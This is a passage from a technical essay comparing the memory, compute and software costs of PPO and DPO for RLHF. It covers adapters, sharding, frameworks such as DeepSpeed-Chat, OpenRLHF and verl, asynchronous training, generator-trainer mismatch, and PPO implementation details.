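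PPO also needs memory to generate text during training. As a model writes, it caches results for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new one. For Llama 7B, this cache takes roughly 0.4 GB per 800-token sequence, or 13 GB for 32 sequences at once. DPO doesn't need the cache because it generates no text during training.

### Measurements at Microsoft

*Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared several versions of PPO on Llama 7B, with a reward model of the same size and 800-token sequences from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. One version, LoRA-PPO, trains small add-on matrices instead of the full weights. Another, Hydra-PPO, does the same and also shares one set of base weights among PPO's four models.

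| | Batch size | Models (GB) | Activations (GB) | Total (GB) | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PPO (estimate) | 1 | 111.8 | 101.3 | 220 | – |
| LoRA-PPO | 1 | 53.2 | 12.5 | 68.0 | 18.75 |
| Hydra-PPO | 4 | 15.9 | 52.8 | 71.1 | 6.47 |

The 220 GB for full PPO and the 252 GB above measure different things, so the first figure doesn't confirm the second. The 252 GB counts one copy of everything, wherever it is stored, and leaves out activations. The 220 GB, from Santacroce and colleagues, includes activations and is the memory needed on each GPU of an eight-GPU machine.

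Their appendix on the experiments supplies the rest of the explanation. The software used a scheme called ZeRO-1, which divides the optimizer's 12 bytes per parameter among the GPUs but leaves a full copy of the 16-bit weights and gradients on each one. On eight GPUs, a model in training then takes 4 + 12/8 = 5.5 bytes per parameter on each, or 38.5 GB. Two such models and two frozen ones come to 105 GB, which is close to the 111.8 GB in the table. (It is a coincidence that 111.8 GB is also close to the 112 GB for supervised fine-tuning.)

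Full PPO didn't fit on their machine, so the first row is an extrapolation. They ran it on the smaller OPT-1.3B and scaled the results up by the ratio they had seen with LoRA-PPO. The figure for the models agrees well with the arithmetic. The figure for activations is harder to believe, since it is eight times LoRA-PPO's at the same batch size and about 40 times the rule of thumb for one sequence in one model. The scaling may have inflated it. But the models alone would have overflowed an 80 GB GPU, so full PPO would not have fit in this set-up however much memory the activations took.

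### Adapters and shared models

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices:

$$h_{\text{out}}=\Big(W+\frac{\alpha}{k}BA\Big)h_{\text{in}}$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With rank $k=8$, $A$ and $B$ together contain about 65,000, and only these need gradients and optimizer states.

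Sun and colleagues put rank-8 adapters on the attention layers and trained 16.7 million parameters. These take about 0.3 GB at 16 bytes each, compared with 224 GB for a fully trained policy and value model. The four frozen sets of weights would still take 56 GB at 7 billion parameters each. Llama 7B has slightly fewer, so the table lists 53.2 GB for LoRA-PPO's models. Sun and colleagues ran PPO on two A100s instead of eight.

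Adapters add settings to choose, such as the scaling factor $\alpha$, which Sun and colleagues called "a critical decision". They used 64 and found that the default of 1 lowered their win rate by about 6 percentage points. They also started from AlpacaFarm's published fine-tuned model and reward model, which they downloaded. By their count, full training for those two earlier stages took four A100s, so a group with two would have had to download the models too or use LoRA for those stages as well.

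When the policy is a frozen model plus an adapter, PPO doesn't need a separate copy of the reference model. The frozen part is the reference model, so switching the adapter off for one forward pass gives the reference probabilities. Santacroce and colleagues call this Dynamic LoRA and recover the reward model from the value model in the same way, so four models need only two full sets of weights. This adds very little computation, because PPO has to make the reference and reward passes anyway. It requires adapters, since full training would overwrite the weights that the reference model needs. Santacroce and colleagues report saving about 20% of memory with no change in performance. That is roughly one 14 GB copy out of 68 GB. Removing two copies should save twice as much, so they may have counted the saving from only one of the two pairs of models.

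Hydra-PPO reduces PPO to a single set of weights by giving one model two output layers, or heads. One head predicts the next token and the other produces a reward. Santacroce and colleagues train both heads together before PPO begins, using the ordinary fine-tuning loss plus, in most runs, 0.1 times the reward-model loss. During PPO they add one adapter for the policy and another for the value model. With both adapters off, the same weights serve as the reference model through the first head and as the reward model through the second.

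Sharing weights ties together two stages that are otherwise independent. The first stage needs ranked responses instead of plain demonstrations. Only pairs that contain the best-ranked response are suitable, because the language head would learn to imitate inferior responses from the other pairs. Retraining the shared weights for better rewards also changes the reference model. A version with one adapter for both the policy and the value model saved another 1.6 GB, but it was highly unstable and took several attempts to tune.

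Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, needed only one full set of weights, without the joint training. They kept their fine-tuned model in GPU memory and added separate adapters and heads for the policy, value model and reward model. Their reward model performed about as well with rank-128 adapters as with full training. They used this arrangement for models with 7 and 29 billion parameters. At the larger size, one set of 16-bit weights takes 58 GB, compared with 232 GB for four.

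Hydra-PPO's models took 37 GB less memory than LoRA-PPO's, and Santacroce and colleagues used the space to process four samples at a time instead of one. Activation memory per sample hardly changed (13.2 GB against 12.5 GB). The time per sample fell by 65%, almost entirely because generating four responses together is more efficient than generating them one at a time.

### Sharding and offloading

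Training all the weights requires splitting the memory load across GPUs instead. ZeRO, introduced by Rajbhandari and colleagues, has three stages. The first divides the optimizer states among the GPUs, the second also divides the gradients, and the third also divides the weights. On eight GPUs, the models in a 7-billion-parameter PPO run would take 105 GB per GPU with the first stage and 80.5 GB with the second, both too much for an 80 GB card. With the third stage, they would take 31.5 GB if the frozen models were divided too.

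The first two stages of ZeRO help PPO less than they help ordinary fine-tuning, because a frozen model has no gradients or optimizer states to divide among GPUs. Without ZeRO, PPO's models need 2.25 times as much memory as supervised fine-tuning's. On eight GPUs, the ratio per GPU rises to 2.7 with the first stage and 3.1 with the second. The third stage brings it back to 2.25 by dividing the weights too, but the GPUs must then fetch each layer's weights from one another, which increases communication by half.

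Another remedy is to move the frozen models to the computer's main (CPU) memory, which is larger and cheaper than the GPU's. PPO needs the reference and reward models only when it scores a new batch, so they can leave the GPU while the policy and value model train. However, the link between the two memories is slow. Rajbhandari and colleagues cite earlier systems that spent up to half of their training time on transfers, though those systems moved the states of a model in training, which change at every step. A frozen model's weights don't change, so the program never has to copy them back to main memory. At 7 billion parameters, moving the frozen models frees at most 28 of the 252 GB.

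The models can also be put on different GPUs, which is the default in *OpenRLHF* (2024), an open-source framework with options for merging or offloading them. This can leave hardware idle. Sun and colleagues kept the policy and value models on one GPU and the two frozen models on the other, and the second GPU was little used for much of the run.

The savings from these measures are less predictable in practice than the formulas suggest. *Understanding and Alleviating Memory Consumption in RLHF for LLMs* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested them on four 24 GB consumer GPUs, with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, a 350-million-parameter value model and LoRA. Peak memory per GPU was 18.8 GB with no measures, 15.6 GB with ZeRO's first stage and 14.5 GB with the second, but rose to 17.3 GB with the third. On A100s, in another framework, the third stage raised the peak for Llama-2-7B from 56.2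 to 60.5 GB.

The wasted memory was due to fragmentation, not to the PPO algorithm itself. PPO alternates between generating, scoring and training, which need blocks of memory of different sizes. PyTorch keeps freed blocks for reuse, but many of those left over from generation and scoring were too small for the training step. With every memory-saving measure switched on, the small model's memory use peaked at 11.8 GB, about half of it wasted in this way. Adding a single command to release the unused blocks after each phase cut the peak to 5.9 GB. In the cases where the command helped, it saved 25% of the memory on average and added about 2% to the running time.

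### What the savings did to quality

Santacroce and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to 500 prompts per dataset on a scale from 0 to 9, three times each, and compared the average grades. These are the expected win rates of each Llama 7B model against the other methods they tested:

| Dataset | Supervised fine-tuning | LoRA-PPO | Hydra-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-LLM (instructions) | 48.18 | 48.8 | 54.13 |
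| Open-source assistant data | 48.35 | 49.03 | 51 |
| Summarization | 45.95 | 55.48 | 61.58 |
| StackExchange | 51.73 | 49.4 | 55.38 |
| Average | 48.55 | 50.68 | 55.52 |

LoRA-PPO improved summaries a lot but barely improved results on the two assistant datasets. On StackExchange, whose questions are very diverse and specific, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning. Models there often learned to repeat their answers during PPO, and several attempts to stop this in LoRA-PPO failed. The reward model scored LoRA-PPO's answers higher than the fine-tuned model's 89.8% of the time. GPT-4 judged them better 42.0% of the time and worse 46.4% of the time, with the rest ties. This is reward over-optimization against a weak reward model, which had picked the better answer in only 63.9% of validation pairs. The score of 49.4 may be too high, since the researchers cut off each answer at the first repeated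 five-word phrase before grading it.

Adapters alone don't explain the failure, because Hydra-PPO also used them, with a reward model that was hardly more accurate (64.2%), and didn't fall into repetition. But Hydra-PPO didn't outperform LoRA-PPO with every model. With OPT-1.3B, it averaged 52.33 and LoRA-PPO averaged 56.6, perhaps because a small model has less capacity for a second task.

Santacroce and colleagues couldn't run full PPO, so they couldn't measure how much LoRA itself reduces quality. Sun and colleagues also lacked the hardware for full PPO, but they came closer by comparing their LoRA model with AlpacaFarm's fully trained PPO model. Judged by a pool of language models against OpenAI's text-davinci-003, the LoRA model won 47.5% of comparisons and AlpacaFarm's won 46.7%. The LoRA model used the same KL penalty but was trained for longer. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement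 Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), researchers at Google compared LoRA with full PPO directly on six datasets and found comparable quality, with up to 27% less memory in the reinforcement-learning stage. Microsoft's drop from 220 to 68 GB was far larger, so the saving depends heavily on the set-up.

Later work also supports LoRA. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes results in which LoRA matched full training in reinforcement learning, even at minimal ranks. The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning updates need little capacity, so a small adapter is enough.

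### Compute

A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so training a model on a response takes about as much as three forward passes. For each of the two responses in a pair, DPO makes one training pass with the policy and one forward pass with the reference model, which is equivalent to eight forward passes per pair. PPO with four models of equal size uses one forward pass to generate a response and three to evaluate it. Each training pass updates both the policy and the value model, which takes the equivalent of six forward passes. With four training passes per batch, as in the run by Huang and colleagues, the total is 28 per response.

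The number of responses makes a bigger difference to compute. Huang and colleagues generated a million responses for PPO but used only 92,858 pairs for DPO. If the models and sequences were of similar size, the PPO run took nearly 40 times as much computation as the DPO run. Adapters save part of each backward pass at best, because every response still passes through the whole model.

A smaller reward model helps more. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) describes a Microsoft system that combined a 13-billion-parameter policy with a 350-million-parameter reward model. Because the reward model and critic are so small and there is only one training pass, each response takes about five forward passes, one of them for generation. This agrees with the paper's estimate that generation made up about 20% of the computation, though it took a much larger share of the time. On eight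 40 GB A100s, supervised fine-tuning took 2.5 hours, reward model training took 15 minutes and PPO took 10.8 hours.

### How much of the memory was avoidable

Using a small reward model also nearly eliminates PPO's extra memory. By the 16-byte count, DPO and PPO both need 234 GB for a 13-billion-parameter policy and its reference model. PPO's value model and reward model, at 350 million parameters each, together add about 6 GB, or 3%. The proportion is about the same for OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter policy with its 6-billion-parameter reward model. PPO needed twice as much memory as DPO only when the reward and value models were as large as the policy.

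A small reward model may give worse guidance. Kutalev and Markoff argue that the reward model should, if anything, be larger than the policy, since it has to tell apart answers that are equally likely under the policy. They support this with an analogy to image-generating networks but no experiment on size. Those who wanted a large reward model could use adapters instead. DPO can also use adapters and recover its reference model in the same way, so the fair comparison is between Hydra-PPO, with one base model and two adapters, and DPO, with one base model and one adapter. By Santacroce and colleagues' measurements, the second adapter takes up 1.6 GB.

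Unlike DPO, PPO needs a reference model and a reward model throughout training, because both must evaluate responses the policy has just generated. But neither model has to be in GPU memory during the update or have its own weights. PPO also needs a value model, but it doesn't have to be a full-size model with its own optimizer states. A value model of that kind accounted for 112 of the 126 GB by which PPO's memory use exceeded DPO's.

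The tooling explanation holds up well on memory. Microsoft released the DeepSpeed-Chat software in April 2023, before the DPO paper appeared, and the papers by Sun and Santacroce followed in September. Together, the software and the methods in these papers removed most of the extra memory PPO needed. The simplification explanation was also correct that most of this extra memory went to the value model. The algorithm explanation is stronger on compute, because PPO has to generate and score new responses throughout the run however the models are stored.

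## The training software of 2023 and what replaced it

DPO only involves training a model, while PPO also involves generating text with it, using new weights after every batch. Several programs in 2023 could train large models on many GPUs. But as Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *trlX*, which presented their own library, the well-known ones were not designed for reinforcement learning, and adapting them would have taken significant work.

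### Why writing and training need different layouts

During training, a model processes all the tokens of a finished response at once, but it generates a response one token at a time, and each token requires reading all the weights from GPU memory. An A100 reads about 2 TB per second, so reading the 14 GB of weights in a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 7 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.05 milliseconds, so the processor is idle most of the time.

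Generating many responses at once is faster because each pass through the weights then produces a token for every response. But each response needs its own cache of earlier tokens, and in PPO the other models take up memory that these caches could use.

The two jobs also call for different ways of dividing the model among GPUs. Tensor parallelism gives each GPU a slice of every weight matrix, and the GPUs combine their partial results at each layer. Training tends to run better with many slices, which spread the heavy computation over more GPUs. Generation runs better with fewer slices and several complete copies of the model, each generating a share of the responses. Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *HybridFlow*, measured the difference on 16 A100s with a 7-billion-parameter model trained in eight slices. Using two slices per copy for generation instead of eight cut the generation time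 by 60%. For a 13-billion-parameter model, four slices worked best and cut the time by 36%.

A program that uses both layouts has to rearrange the weights after every update. For a 70-billion-parameter model, this means moving 140 GB, which can take more than a third of an iteration when the two jobs run on different GPUs.

### Where the time went

*OpenRLHF* reports that generation took 80% of the time when its developers profiled PPO on Llama 2 7B. They also timed each stage in their own framework and in DeepSpeed-Chat, which they had tuned as well as they could. These are the seconds needed for 1,024 prompts, on 16 A800 GPUs for the 7-billion-parameter model and 32 for the 70-billion one:

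| | DeepSpeed-Chat, 7B | OpenRLHF, 7B | DeepSpeed-Chat, 70B | OpenRLHF, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 590 | 263 | 3,473 | 2,253 |
| Moving weights to the generator | 66 | 4 | 1,158 | 112 |
| Scoring | 74 | 33 | 2,013 | 323 |
| Training | 126 | 171 | 3,763 | 1,801 |
| Total | 855 | 471 | 10,407 | 4,489 |

Generation took 69% of DeepSpeed-Chat's time at 7 billion parameters but only a third at 70 billion, because the other stages slowed down even more. Most academic groups worked at the smaller size, so generation was their main problem. Havrilla and colleagues report that generation was also slow in trlX, where a response could take ten times as long to generate as a forward and backward pass on it.

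### What an outside team could use in 2023

TRL, Hugging Face's library, began as a small reimplementation of OpenAI's 2019 code for steering the sentiment of generated text. According to *OpenRLHF*, its PPO trainer had no fast inference engine and could not fully train a 7-billion-parameter model on four RTX 4090 consumer GPUs. It merged the policy and value model into one network, which saved memory but ruled out the recommended practice of starting the value model from the reward model. These criticisms come from a competitor, but Havrilla and colleagues, also competitors, called TRL's way of dividing large models far less efficient than the alternatives.

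trlX, from a group called CarperAI, handled models of up to 20 billion parameters on a single machine. For anything larger it relied on Nvidia's NeMo software, and the 2023 paper describes training at up to 70 billion parameters that way. PPO was not available on NeMo from the start, however. An older project description from CarperAI lists it as still pending there, with only an offline method ready for use. trlX was about as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat at moderate sizes. With a 6.7-billion-parameter model it processed 0.41 samples per second per GPU, against 0.44 for DeepSpeed-Chat.

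DeepSpeed-Chat was the first of the three to treat generation as the main engineering problem. Its Hybrid Engine kept one copy of the policy, dividing the weights with ZeRO for training and switching to tensor parallelism and special inference code for generation. On one machine with eight A100s, Yao and colleagues at Microsoft measured speeds 1.4 to 10.5 times those of Hugging Face models with PyTorch's standard data-parallel training, and 6 to 19 times those of the Colossal-AI library. They estimated that existing systems used less than 5% of what the hardware could do.

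The DeepSpeed-Chat paper reported that PPO on a 6.7-billion-parameter model took 4.1 hours on eight 80 GB A100s and cost $132 on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The run generated about 132,000 responses of 256 tokens each and used a reward model of only 350 million parameters. A university group could afford this, so the price of renting GPUs can't by itself explain why so few groups ran PPO.

Getting the software to work on a different model was harder. The published timings were for OPT, an older family of models, and the Hybrid Engine supported only a limited range of architectures. OpenRLHF's developers had to fix bugs in it before it could run Llama 2. DeepSpeed-Chat also left out some programming details that other libraries used to keep PPO stable. Changing the algorithm was also hard, because the code mixed computation with data transfer between GPUs. Sheng and colleagues thought that adding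 another form of parallelism might mean rewriting the whole system.

Teams also had no trusted open implementation to check their code against. In October 2023, Huang and colleagues published a reproduction of OpenAI's 2019 code, along with a checklist of implementation details. Havrilla and colleagues reported that human judges preferred models trained with trlX to baselines about as often as in the original papers, which suggests that the trlX code basically worked. But nobody openly reproduced how OpenAI's summarization results improved with model size until Huang and colleagues did in March 2024. Until then, a team whose run failed could not easily tell whether the cause was a bug or a weakness of the algorithm.

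Hu (2024), who helped build this software as first author of OpenRLHF, recommended iterative DPO for its "engineering convenience". In this method, the policy generates 10,000 to 20,000 responses, a reward model selects the best and worst for each prompt, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The cycle repeats three to ten times, compared with 50 to 100 rounds of generation in PPO. With so few switches between generation and training, the two can run as separate programs, without ever loading all the models together.

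### Fast inference engines and separate placement

vLLM is an open-source program for serving language models to many users at once. It manages the cache in small blocks, so a short response doesn't tie up the memory that a long one would need, and it starts a new response as soon as another ends. To use it in PPO, the trainer has to send it the new weights after every update. In OpenRLHF's 7-billion-parameter run this took 4 seconds out of 471.

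Per GPU, OpenRLHF generated about nine times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat, a larger gain than the table shows. DeepSpeed-Chat generated on all 16 GPUs, whereas OpenRLHF gave vLLM only four and still finished in less than half the time. Part of the gain came from keeping other models off vLLM's four GPUs, which left more room for the cache. A scheduler called Ray passed work between those GPUs and the 12 that held PPO's four models.

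OpenRLHF's developers measured speed-ups of 1.8 times at 7 billion parameters and 2.3 to 2.5 times at larger sizes, compared with a version of DeepSpeed-Chat they had tuned and ran on the same number of GPUs. At 70 billion parameters, faster generation accounted for only about a fifth of the time saved. The rest came from faster training, scoring and weight transfers. DeepSpeed-Chat was slower at all three because it had to split the models into more pieces and keep the frozen models in CPU memory.

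Separate placement still left GPUs idle, as it had for Sun and colleagues. In the 7-billion-parameter run, generation took 56% of the time but used only a quarter of the GPUs, so at least two fifths of GPU time went unused.

Sheng and colleagues compared placements within their own software, so differences in inference engine did not affect the comparison. On 16 to 64 GPUs, putting all four models on the same GPUs and running them in turn was fastest. Fully separate placement was fastest only for a 13-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs. OpenRLHF's advantage on small clusters therefore probably came more from vLLM than from keeping the models on separate GPUs.

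### Resharding on the same GPUs

HybridFlow, which researchers at the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance released under the name verl, runs training and generation on the same GPUs and rearranges the weights between the two stages. It groups the GPUs for generation so that each can reuse the slice of the model it already has. This avoids the simplest method, in which every GPU collects the whole model and then keeps the part it needs.

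Suppose four GPUs each train a quarter of a model, and generation works best with two copies, each split in half across two GPUs. The usual grouping puts the first copy on GPUs 1 and 2 and the second on GPUs 3 and 4. GPU 2 then needs the second half of the model for generation, but the quarter it trained is in the first half, so it has to store that quarter separately. HybridFlow instead pairs GPU 1 with GPU 3 and GPU 2 with GPU 4. GPUs 1 and 2 then both need the first half, and each already holds one of its two quarters, so they only have to exchange them. GPUs 3 and 4 do the same with the second half. Each GPU receives a quarter of the model instead of three quarters, and never has to hold more than half.

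For models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, on up to 128 A100s, Sheng and colleagues report these speed-ups for PPO:

| Baseline | Average speed-up | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat 0.14.0 | 3.67 | 7.84 |
| OpenRLHF 0.2.5 | 3.25 | 5.93 |
| NeMo-Aligner 0.2.0 | 12.52 | 20.57 |

The abstract highlights the last number, but that number mostly reflects a weakness of NeMo-Aligner, Nvidia's alignment library. The version tested kept no cache during generation, which took up to 81% of its time. The test also forced all responses to the same length, because some baselines couldn't replace finished responses with new ones. This kept the comparison fair but left out delays from waiting for unusually long responses.

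Later papers report smaller but still substantial differences. *RLHFSpec* (2025) describes a system built on verl that was up to 3.01 times as fast as OpenRLHF and 1.50 times as fast as verl on one dataset. That would make verl about twice as fast as OpenRLHF. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), which compared libraries to choose one for its own experiments, reports that verl was 2 to 2.5 times as fast as TRL.

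verl also made it easier to try other algorithms. A single control program calls each model in turn, and PPO takes eight lines of it. To run ReMax, the method from Li and colleagues that drops the value model, one deletes the lines for the value model and adds a second call for generation. This made the simplification explanation much cheaper to test.

### What a 7-billion-parameter run costs now

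The content-moderation comparison gives a rough idea of current training speeds. With a 7-billion-parameter model, verl processed 1,500 tokens per second per GPU on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 4,600 on one of the moderation tasks. TRL processed 730 and 1,854 on the same tasks. These counts include prompt tokens, which a model processes much faster than it generates new ones, so differences in prompt length may explain part of the gap between the tasks.

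DeepSpeed-Chat's $132 run in 2023 processed 135 million tokens in 33 GPU-hours, or about 1,140 per second per GPU. At verl's speeds, the same number of tokens would take 25 or 8 GPU-hours, which would cost $100 or $33 at the 2023 price of about $4 per GPU-hour. These estimates ignore differences in hardware and workload, and the 2023 run used a favorable set-up with very small reward and value models.

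Longer responses can easily cancel the saving. A hypothetical run with 100,000 responses of 8,000 tokens each would cost about $600 at 1,500 tokens per second, and more in practice because long responses need larger caches. The reward model adds relatively little to the total. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) reports 122 seconds per training step on eight A800s with random rewards and 132 seconds with a learned reward model.

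### Generating and training at the same time

In all these systems, training and generation can still alternate, each waiting for the other to finish. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran them at the same time, so that while the trainer learns from one batch, the generator produces the next with slightly older weights. They trained Llama 3.1 8B 40% faster than in a synchronous run, with the same final performance.

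Overlapping generation and training can't reduce the total time below that of the slower job. In OpenRLHF's 7-billion-parameter run, a perfect overlap would have cut the time from 471 seconds to 263, the time generation took, for a speed-up of 1.8 times. Overlapping helps more when response lengths vary widely, because a synchronous program has to wait for the longest response in each batch. *DORA* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a system that runs several versions of the policy at once so that long responses don't delay the others. The system reached up to 2.12 times the overall throughput of synchronous training on open benchmarks.

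The drawback is that the policy learns from responses that an earlier version of it wrote. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested how much of this several algorithms could tolerate. Online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to responses generated during training, was the most robust, and larger policies tolerated more than smaller ones.

AReaL, another asynchronous system, limits how old the responses may be. When new weights arrive, it interrupts responses in progress, recomputes their caches and continues them with the new policy (*Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). One response can therefore contain text from several versions of the policy. Ordinary PPO uses the old policy in the ratio both to correct for which policy generated the response and to anchor the clip. AReaL uses a separate policy for each purpose, so it can correct for old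 data without pulling the current policy back towards a much older version.

Such corrections multiply each response's influence by a weight, the ratio between its probability under the current policy and under the one that wrote it. With old data, a few weights can become enormous. The documentation of a training library, Swift's *Training Inference Mismatch*, measures the damage by the effective sample size, the fraction of responses that really count:

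$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{(\mathbb{E}[w])^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}$$

If 99 responses in a batch of 100 have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about four, or 0.04 of the batch. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a collapse in this fraction reliably predicted noisier gradients. They lower the learning rate when the fraction falls, and report stable training on responses up to 128 updates old.

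Training on old data need not make results worse. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that an objective designed for such data matched or beat Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular online method, on mathematics and programming. GRPO saves memory by omitting the value model, but this makes asynchronous training harder. GRPO scores each response against others to the same prompt, so an update has to wait for the whole group, as *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

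### When the generator and the trainer disagree

A less visible fault can affect even a synchronous system with up-to-date weights. vLLM and the training software use different code for the same computation. Computers round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly, and these differences can grow over many layers. In 2025, Feng Yao, Liyuan Liu and colleagues compared vLLM with FSDP, PyTorch's system for splitting a model across GPUs during training. With identical weights, vLLM sometimes gave a token a probability of 1 when FSDP gave it 0. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) also shows cases in which the most likely next token differs between the inference and training software.

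PPO assumes that the policy it trains also generated the responses. This assumption fails if the inference engine and the trainer use the same weights but assign a token different probabilities, $q$ and $p$. When the trainer recomputes the old probabilities, the usual PPO ratio starts at exactly 1 and doesn't reveal the mismatch. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore adds a second ratio, $k=p/q$. If the engine gave a token 0.10 and the trainer gives it 0.05, the engine samples the token twice as often as the trainer's policy would, and $k=0.5$ halves its influence.

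When the engine gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the trainer gives it 0.20, the ratio $k$ is 20, and that single token could dominate the update. Yao, Liu and their co-workers introduced truncated importance sampling, which caps $k$. With a cap of 2, the token gets a weight of 2 instead of 20, which leaves some bias but much less noise. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that this improved training in standard 16-bit runs. But the method corrects only the choice of each token given the text before it. The inference engine also generated that earlier text, and correcting for this would mean multiplying the ratios of all the earlier tokens, which quickly becomes very noisy.

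Besides rounding, converting a response to text and back into tokens can cause a mismatch between training and inference, because the trainer may receive a different sequence from the one the policy wrote. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a simple fix, which is to pass on the original token numbers. For rounding, it lists inference code whose results don't depend on how many responses the GPU is processing, and a 16-bit number format with finer rounding. It also distinguishes the numerical discrepancy, which stays about the same throughout training, from the lag of an asynchronous generator, which grows as the policy changes.

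When a report describes unstable reinforcement learning, the cause may be the algorithm or its settings, but it may also be that the fast generator isn't quite the model that the trainer is updating. This mismatch may have existed before anyone diagnosed it, since DeepSpeed-Chat already used separate inference code in 2023. verl now corrects for differences between the generator and trainer in software, precision and model age (documented under *Rollout Correction*). Swift can log the size of the mismatch without changing the training, so a user can check for it before blaming the algorithm.

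## Implementation details and sensitivity to settings

A PPO run can finish without an error message, with a stable loss and a rising reward, and still produce a model that people like no better than the starting model. This is harder to handle than a crash because the usual logs show no reason to stop the run. In 2023, PPO's critics made two complaints that predate RLHF: published descriptions left out details the method needed, and small changes in settings could ruin a run.

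### PPO's code-level choices before language models

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared the standard PPO code with the paper that introduced the algorithm and found nine changes that the paper barely described or left out. For example, the code divided rewards by a running measure of their spread and clipped the value model's predictions much as PPO clips the policy.

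"Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients" tested all 16 combinations of four of PPO's code-level changes on two simulated walking robots. It tuned the learning rate for each combination and trained with five random seeds to measure how much the results varied by chance. PPO reached its highest reward only with reward scaling, a learning rate that fell during training, and specially scaled starting weights. The code-level changes affected the final reward more than the choice between PPO and TRPO, the older algorithm PPO grew out of. Most of PPO's lead over TRPO came from these changes rather than from clipping, which people had credited for it.

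Engstrom and colleagues also suggested why PPO is sensitive to the learning rate. Every ratio is 1 at the start of each batch, so the clip has no effect on the first step. How far the policy moves in that step depends only on the learning rate and the slope of the objective. If the step raises a good action's ratio from 1 to 1.5, the clip removes that action's gradient but doesn't pull the ratio back to the limit of 1.2. In their runs, the largest ratios regularly exceeded the limit, even with the best settings they found.

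Four of the nine changes have no obvious use in a pretrained language model, because they concern the scaling of a robot's sensor readings, the type of activation function or the random starting weights. The other five had to be retested on language models to see whether they help.

### Rising reward without better answers

Zheng and colleagues did much of that testing in 2023. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model, already fine-tuned on a million instruction examples, and ran plain PPO on 20,000 prompts about helpfulness and 8,000 about harmlessness. The training loss converged and the reward rose, but when people and GPT-4 compared the responses with the starting model's, higher reward didn't mean better responses. The policy had settled into fixed patterns of writing that the reward model overrated, which the researchers call pattern collapse.

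They looked for measurements that would reveal a collapse without a human judge, and found three that changed sharply when reward and human judgement diverged.

The simplest is the average length of the responses, since a collapsed policy wrote uniformly longer ones. Another is perplexity, which measures how uncertain the policy is about its own text:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

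A perplexity of 4 means that the policy gave its tokens a geometric mean probability of one in four. Perplexity falls when a policy collapses, because the policy repeats the same phrases and assigns them high probability. The KL divergence from the reference model grows as the responses move outside the range that the reward model can score reliably.

PPO already computes everything these measurements need, so logging them adds almost no overhead. Interpreting them is harder, because length and perplexity changed in much the same way early in every run, including those that stayed stable. Zheng and colleagues suspected that a bias in the reward model caused these changes, and they give no threshold for stopping a run. The distribution of rewards is another clue, since it kept its shape while training was stable and grew a long tail after the collapse.

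Accuracy, the standard check on a reward model, could also be misleading. The researchers' reward model was about as accurate after 200 training steps as after a full pass over the data, but PPO gave unsatisfactory results when they started it from the 200-step version.

The plain PPO runs that collapsed appear to have left out the KL penalty, which Zheng and colleagues tested separately as one of several possible remedies. OpenAI's published method had included that penalty since 2019. The collapses are therefore better evidence of what happens without the penalty than of how often a complete PPO implementation would fail.

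### PPO-max

The remedies fell into two groups. The first kept the numbers used in the update within bounds, either by dividing rewards by their running standard deviation, or by also subtracting their mean and clipping extreme values, or by doing the same to the advantages. Reward scaling, which had mattered a lot for walking robots, made no visible difference here. Strict limits on rewards or advantages steadied training for a while, but with rewards clipped at 0.3 all the warning signs kept rising slowly, which suggested that training would still collapse later. Combining remedies could also backfire, because changes to the advantages and to the value loss worked against each other.

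The second group limits how far the policy can move. Zheng and colleagues tried a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05, an entropy bonus, and a change to PPO's ratio to measure distance from the reference model instead of the latest policy. An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more tokens, which makes it harder for the policy to settle on one pattern. Every method they tried could make training converge, but only the KL penalty and the entropy bonus kept it stable for long.

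They recommended the KL penalty over the entropy bonus because the bonus was so sensitive to its settings. The bonus needs a cap, since the policy can otherwise keep increasing its reward by raising its entropy, and changing the cap by only 10% made their runs fail. Anthropic's researchers had earlier used a KL coefficient of 0.001 and seen no significant effect from the penalty, so even its importance varied between teams.

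The resulting recipe, PPO-max, works as follows:

- Normalize and clip each reward, using the mean and variance of past rewards, and then apply the KL penalty.
- Start the value model as a copy of the reward model and train it alone for a while before the policy changes.
- Store only a small number of responses before each update, so that they stay close to what the current policy would write.
- Clip the value loss and the overall size of the gradient.
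- Mix in some ordinary pretraining text, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

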